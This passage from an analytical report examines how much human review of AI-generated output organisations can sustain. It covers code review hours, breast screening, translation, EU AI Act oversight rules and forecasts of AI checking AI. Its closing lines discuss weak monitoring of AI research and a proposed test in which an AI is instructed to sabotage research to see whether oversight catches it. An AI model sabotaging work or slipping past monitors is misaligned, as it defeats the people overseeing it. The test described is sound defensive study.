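Timing could explain even more. Suppose Anthropic had reported 54 flaws a day for 94 days and maintainers fixed every one exactly 90 days after receiving it. The ledger would then show about 216 fixed and 4,860 open, almost the same as the real count, even though nobody had neglected a report. A count from one day therefore can't show whether the queue will ever clear. That would require knowing how old the open reports are and whether monthly fixes are catching up with monthly reports.

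If maintainers do have a backlog of reports, slowing the search for flaws would shorten it, but attackers could still find the flaws. Sorting the reports by severity would help more, as would sending a tested fix with each one so that maintainers have less to do.

### The methods compared

| Method | Effect on human review hours | What it tends to miss | Where people use it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random sample of fixed size | Stay the same as volume grows | Rare severe errors, sudden changes | Unread documents in lawsuits |
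| Sorting by risk | Fall, but by less than the number of reads | Errors that the sorter rates as safe | Breast screening |
| Tapering | Start high, then fall to a small share of cases | Harms too rare to appear in the early cases | Utah's prescribing pilots |
| Cap per submitter | Fall only if few new people submit | Poor work that stays under the cap | arXiv |
| Closing to outsiders | Fall sharply for outside work | Insiders' errors that outsiders would have fixed | tldraw |
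| Checks by the author | Fall for colleagues, may rise in total | Misunderstandings that the author doesn't notice | Debian |
| No limit | Rise until reviewers run out of time, then a queue grows | Serious flaws waiting in the queue | AI-found security flaws |

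## How much human oversight of AI output can be kept up?

An organisation can estimate how much AI output its staff can check by rearranging the formula for review hours:

sustainable volume = reviewers × hours each ÷ (r × t)

If ten programmers each spend 15 hours a month on review, and each code change gets one 20-minute reading, they can review 450 changes a month.

At the firm that set out to double its output, He and colleagues counted 44.3 code changes per active developer in April 2026. If colleagues read every change once and each reading takes 20 minutes, each developer has to spend about 15 hours a month on review. At ten times the volume, review would take each developer 148 hours a month, which is a full-time job.

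The table gives the monthly hours of review per developer for different amounts of human time per change (r × t).

| Changes per developer per month | 2 minutes | 10 minutes | 20 minutes | 40 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 44 (April 2026) | 1.5 | 7 | 15 | 30 |
| 89 (twice as many) | 3 | 15 | 30 | 59 |
| 443 (ten times as many) | 15 | 74 | 148 | 295 |

If volume grows tenfold, a team can hold review at 15 hours a month only by cutting the average human time per change to two minutes. It could skim every change or read one in ten properly. But the time per change may rise instead, because changes at this firm have become longer. If reading time grew in proportion to the median change, from 20 minutes to 35, full review would take 26 hours a month even before volume grew.

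The formula also leaves out the work that follows a reading. For every 100 women in Norwegian breast screening, Hovda and colleagues allow 200 minutes of reading, 90 minutes of discussion and 192 minutes of follow-up visits. Replacing one of the two readers with AI removes 100 of those 482 minutes. If nothing else changed, the same radiologists could screen 26 per cent more women. They could screen twice as many only if reading were their only work.

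### Money, people and attention

Money is not yet the tightest limit on review at the software firm. At an assumed 75 dollars an hour, a 20-minute review costs 25 dollars. The firm already spends about 19 dollars per change on one AI tool, a figure that rose more than tenfold between July 2025 and April 2026, so it can probably afford to have someone read each change. At ten times the volume, though, full review would cost about 11,000 dollars a month per developer.

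The company would also need one extra full-time reviewer for every developer, and those reviewers would have to know the code. Existing staff can review some of the additional changes. The median respondent to the survey by Newman and colleagues spent 6 to 10 hours a week on review, enough time for 78 to 130 changes a month at 20 minutes each. That is 1.8 to 2.9 times what a developer at the other firm produced in April 2026. If output per developer kept doubling every year, it would reach that limit within 10 to 19 months. Programmers who review less than these respondents would reach their limit sooner.

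Reviewers are likely to run out of attention before they run out of working hours. In the same survey, 53 per cent said they had less patience and focus for review than before AI-written code, and 19 per cent disagreed. If a reviewer can read carefully for three hours a day, they can review 189 changes in a month of 21 working days, about four times the April volume. A manager who schedules 148 hours of review instead may well get all the changes approved, but the reviewer will probably catch fewer mistakes in the later ones.

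The same problem arises outside software. Ben Green, who studies government algorithms at the University of Michigan, gave the example of people who review decisions to ban Gmail accounts. He said in the Ford School's *Green describes practical problems with algorithm oversight* (2025) that these reviewers are "on a tight schedule" and may not be good at judging such decisions.

### Where the next reviewers come from

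Organisations can't quickly overcome these limits by hiring, because people usually learn to review by doing the work they will later check, which takes years in fields such as radiology. Catalini and colleagues warn that AI now does much of the work that beginners used to learn from.

A drop in recruitment takes years to affect the number of reviewers. Suppose a profession has 1,000 qualified reviewers with 30-year careers, so that about 33 retire and 33 qualify each year. If employers halve the number of trainees and training takes six years, the number of reviewers stays the same for six years. It then falls by about 17 a year, to about 830 after ten more years. Employers who then decide to train more people have to wait another six years for them to qualify.

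Early departures shrink the profession much faster than reduced intake does. If 50 of the 1,000 reviewers quit in one year, the profession loses as many people as it would in three years of halved intake.

Translation shows some signs of both problems, though the evidence is thin. ITI reports that 30 of the 381 translators in the British survey wrote that they were considering leaving the profession, mostly because of too little work or low rates. The summary doesn't give their level of experience, but it does note that experienced translators were less engaged with post-editing, so the people best able to correct a machine may be the least willing to do it. Higher rates might bring some of them back, but that wouldn't work for trainees who were never hired.

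In software, code review has also served as training. Newman and colleagues found that 62 per cent of respondents felt their review exchanges with authors were now less like mentoring, while 19 per cent disagreed. Half said review had become less valuable for learning new ways to write code, and 28 per cent disagreed. One interviewee described being "just a pass through" to the author's AI. Authors who relay review comments to an AI may learn nothing from them.

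Forty-three per cent of respondents agreed that review had become less useful for keeping up their understanding of the code, while 38 per cent disagreed. Only 8 per cent of the sample had started reviewing after AI-written code arrived, so the survey can't show whether the newest reviewers are learning as much as earlier ones did.

### Does relying on AI weaken the skill of checking?

The best evidence that using AI can weaken the skills reviewers need comes from randomised experiments by Shen and Tamkin (2026), which Bodkin and colleagues describe. Developers learned a new programming library with or without AI help. Those with AI weren't significantly faster on average, and they ended up worse at understanding the concepts and at reading code and finding bugs, which is the work a reviewer does.

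These experiments measured how well people acquired a skill, not whether experts lose one they already have. A programmer with twenty years' experience may forget little after a year of using AI. Bodkin and colleagues also cite a 2025 study in which people who wrote essays with a language model remembered less of them and felt less ownership of them. But writing an essay is even less like reviewing.

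The evidence against a loss of skill is weaker still. Programmers who say that AI has improved their reviews are judging how well they review with it, and their ability to review without it may still have declined. A paper by He and colleagues mentions a controlled experiment in which developers had no more trouble extending code that others had written with AI than code written without it. The result is reassuring about the code but is little evidence of anyone's ability to check it.

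Even reviewers who keep all their skills may stop being an independent check. *Constitutive vs. Corrective* (Baum and Laux, 2026) distinguishes people who form a judgement alongside a machine from people who form it through the machine. Among programmers who review with AI, 79 per cent have used it to understand the change. If the AI misdescribes what a change does, an expert who relies on that description can make the same mistake as a novice. After relying on AI, 46 per cent said they worried at least half the time that their review was insufficient.

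Planted errors could also measure the loss of skill if reviewers checked some items without AI every few months. If they caught a smaller share of the errors over time, compared with colleagues who rarely use AI, that would be much better evidence of skill loss than any of these studies.

### Does European law require someone to read every output?

The European Union's AI Act sets detailed requirements for human oversight of "high-risk" AI systems, which include those used in hiring, education, credit and many medical devices. Ordinary translation and code review mostly fall outside this category.

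The current text of the European Commission's *Article 14* requires companies to design these systems so that people can effectively oversee them. The overseers must be able to understand what the system can and can't do, watch for malfunctions, interpret and override its output, and stop the system. They must also be able to "remain aware" of automation bias. How much oversight a system needs depends on its risks, its autonomy and the setting.

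Nothing in this list requires a person to read each output. Article 14 requires that only for systems that identify people from biometric data, such as their faces. At least two people must separately confirm an identification before anyone acts on it, with possible exceptions for police, migration, border control and asylum. Lawmakers could have written the same rule for other systems if they had wanted a person to read every output there too.

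The European Commission's *Article 26* also requires the organisation that uses the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. But the organisation remains free to organise its own resources, and neither article sets a minimum number of hours or share of outputs to check.

Baum and Laux distinguish between a gate and a switch. With a gate, nothing happens until a person approves. With a switch, the system runs by default, and a person can step in to change or stop it. They interpret the oversight in Article 14 as a switch, which counts only if the person is prepared and able to use it.

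Review hours depend heavily on whether oversight is a gate, where staff check every decision before it takes effect, or a switch, where they monitor the system and can turn it off. Suppose a bank's software decides 1,000 loan applications a day, and a proper check takes six minutes. A gate needs 100 hours of staff time a day. With a switch, two people working six hours each could check 120 applications and watch the overall figures for anything unusual.

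The bank may still need the gate under a different law, the EU's data protection regulation. It restricts decisions based solely on automated processing, and lawyers widely take this to mean that a person must take part in the decision. The EU's highest court has held that even producing a credit score can count as an automated decision.

A switch also has to work in time. Staff who review yesterday's loan decisions can improve tomorrow's, but they can't prevent yesterday's from taking effect. Baum and Laux give the example of a car's emergency braking, which happens too fast for anyone to correct. People can control it only in advance, by adjusting how sensitive the brakes are.

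According to *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* (2026), the Commission's draft guidelines keep a system in the high-risk class if the person placed between it and the decision can't in fact overturn its output. Adding such a person therefore doesn't help a company escape these duties.

The definition of "oversight" could decide how many radiologists a breast screening programme needs. Hovda and colleagues treated removing one of the two readers as the most radical saving available, partly because they understood the AI Act to require human oversight of AI decisions in health care. They add that the law still has to define such oversight, and that the definition might one day allow AI to read low-risk scans alone.

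### The delay to 2027 and 2028

Most of these duties were due to apply from August 2026. An amendment in July 2026, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, postponed them because technical standards were late and countries had been slow to set up their enforcement authorities. They now apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone systems, such as those used in employment, education and credit assessment, according to the National Law Review. For AI inside products that have their own safety laws, such as medical devices, the date is 2 August 2028.

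The duties also won't apply to many systems that are on sale before those dates. If a company has lawfully sold or put into service even one unit of a system by then, it can generally keep selling the same model without meeting the new requirements, unless it significantly changes the design. A hospital could therefore buy software in 2029 whose maker never had to design it for human oversight under Article 14. But AI companies often update their products, and a significant design change makes the full duties apply.

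### Can oversight rules make things worse?

Green (2021) examined 41 policies that require human oversight of government algorithms and found two flaws. First, people can't do the checking that the policies expect. Second, by assuming that people can, the policies give governments a reason to adopt faulty algorithms and let vendors and agencies avoid responsibility for the harm those algorithms cause.

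Suppose a welfare office decides 10,000 claims a month, and its new algorithm gets 500 wrong. Officials must approve each decision but have only two minutes to do so, so they catch 100 of the mistakes and let 400 through. If officials made 300 mistakes a month before the algorithm, the oversight rule has helped to justify a system that is worse than the old one. If they made 600, claimants are better off despite the weak oversight. Green's second objection is therefore strongest where nobody has compared the new system with the old.

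He proposes that an agency should first have to justify using an algorithm at all and show evidence that the planned form of human oversight works. The public would then review both, and the agency could go ahead only with democratic approval. This would move much of the human effort from reviewing individual decisions to choosing the system. It would take far fewer hours than reading every decision, but it can't help a claimant whose unusual case the algorithm gets wrong.

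Melanie Fink, a law professor at Leiden, takes a middle position. She agrees that people are bad at checking an algorithm's accuracy, and that officials who are formally responsible but lack enough time or understanding are being set up to fail. But according to Leiden University's *Human in the loop* (2026), she thinks people can do other things well, such as hearing the person affected. An official who can't tell whether a risk score is right can still learn from the claimant that an income figure is out of date. Fink insists that the human must never be the only safeguard.

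Another reply is that regulators could test whether oversight works. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) contrasts checking a list of features with measuring how well the overseers perform. The welfare office would pass a checklist, because an official approves each decision and has a button to reject it. A test with planted mistakes would show that officials catch one in five. Testing answers Green's first objection only if a bad result has consequences, such as requiring more time per case or banning the system.

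The AI Act goes further than requiring human approval, since it also mentions automation bias and requires that overseers have training and real authority. But being aware of a bias doesn't remove it, and mild warnings had no effect in the mammography experiments. Accountability may work better. Bodkin and colleagues cite a 1996 experiment in which people who felt accountable for their decisions checked more and relied less on automation. That supports naming a responsible person, provided the person has time to check.

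### Forecasts of oversight work

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that a growing share of human jobs will consist of controlling AI. They compare this shift with industrialisation, when many people moved from manual work to operating and monitoring machines. Control, as they define it, includes specifying tasks and limiting what a system can do as well as reviewing its output, so review hours could fall while control work grows.

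Post-editing and programmers' review work have both grown, which fits this forecast fairly well. But review can take up a larger share of working time while the number of jobs falls, as has happened in translation.

A second group expects checking to stay scarce. Catalini and colleagues make the economic case, and Anthropic has predicted that human review will become the bottleneck in AI development if people can't review code as fast as its model Claude writes it. Scarcity should raise the price of checking, which makes this forecast easier to test than the first. So far, pay has risen for radiologists, whose supply is restricted, but pay rates for revision have fallen in real terms for Belgian translators, whose supply is much less restricted.

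Others expect AI to do most of the checking while people set the rules and audit the results. Parts of the AI industry already work this way. Boris Cherny, who created Anthropic's programming tool Claude Code, says Anthropic has reached a stage of AI adoption at which automatic reviewers check the code and people step in only for exceptions. He says the company is moving towards the next stage, at which hundreds or thousands of agents run and AI starts most of them. Daniel Selsam, a researcher at OpenAI, wrote that he barely looks at raw code any more.

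Bodkin and colleagues, who report these statements, think approval without understanding is meaningless. They propose "comprehension audits", in which independent auditors pick a piece of research and ask the people responsible to explain it without AI help. If nobody on the team can explain a key part, work on it stops until somebody can.

Auditing a few projects would take much less time than reading everything, but more than the audit hours alone. Suppose a laboratory produces 10,000 code changes a month across 50 projects. Reading each change for 20 minutes would take 3,333 hours, while auditing three projects at 40 hours each would take 120. But the teams don't know which projects the auditors will choose, so they have to understand all 50. If that takes 20 hours per project, the total is 1,120 hours, about a third of the time needed for full review. A team that understands its work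 well can still overlook a bug, so error-checking would still be needed alongside the audits.

More than one of the forecasts could be right, since experts could charge more for a shrinking number of checks while other workers spend more of their week directing AI. Some observations would still favour one forecast over another.

| Forecast | What would support it | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
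| Supervising AI becomes a large share of human work | People in many occupations spend a growing part of the week directing and checking AI | Time spent on supervision falls along with time spent on production |
| Checking stays scarce | Checkers' pay rises faster than other pay, even where no rule limits their number | Rates for checking fall or stagnate while volume grows |
| AI does most of the checking | People read fewer items, and the whole system still catches planted errors | Serious failures increase after people stop reading, or AI checkers miss the errors that AI producers make |

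Companies rarely publish the data needed for the last row. Anthropic and OpenAI report how much of their research AI carries out and how often people intervene, but a low rate of intervention could mean that the AI is reliable or that nobody is looking closely. Bodkin and colleagues describe a more direct test, proposed by Chan and others, in which a company instructs an AI to sabotage the company's research and checks whether the sabotage is caught under normal oversight.
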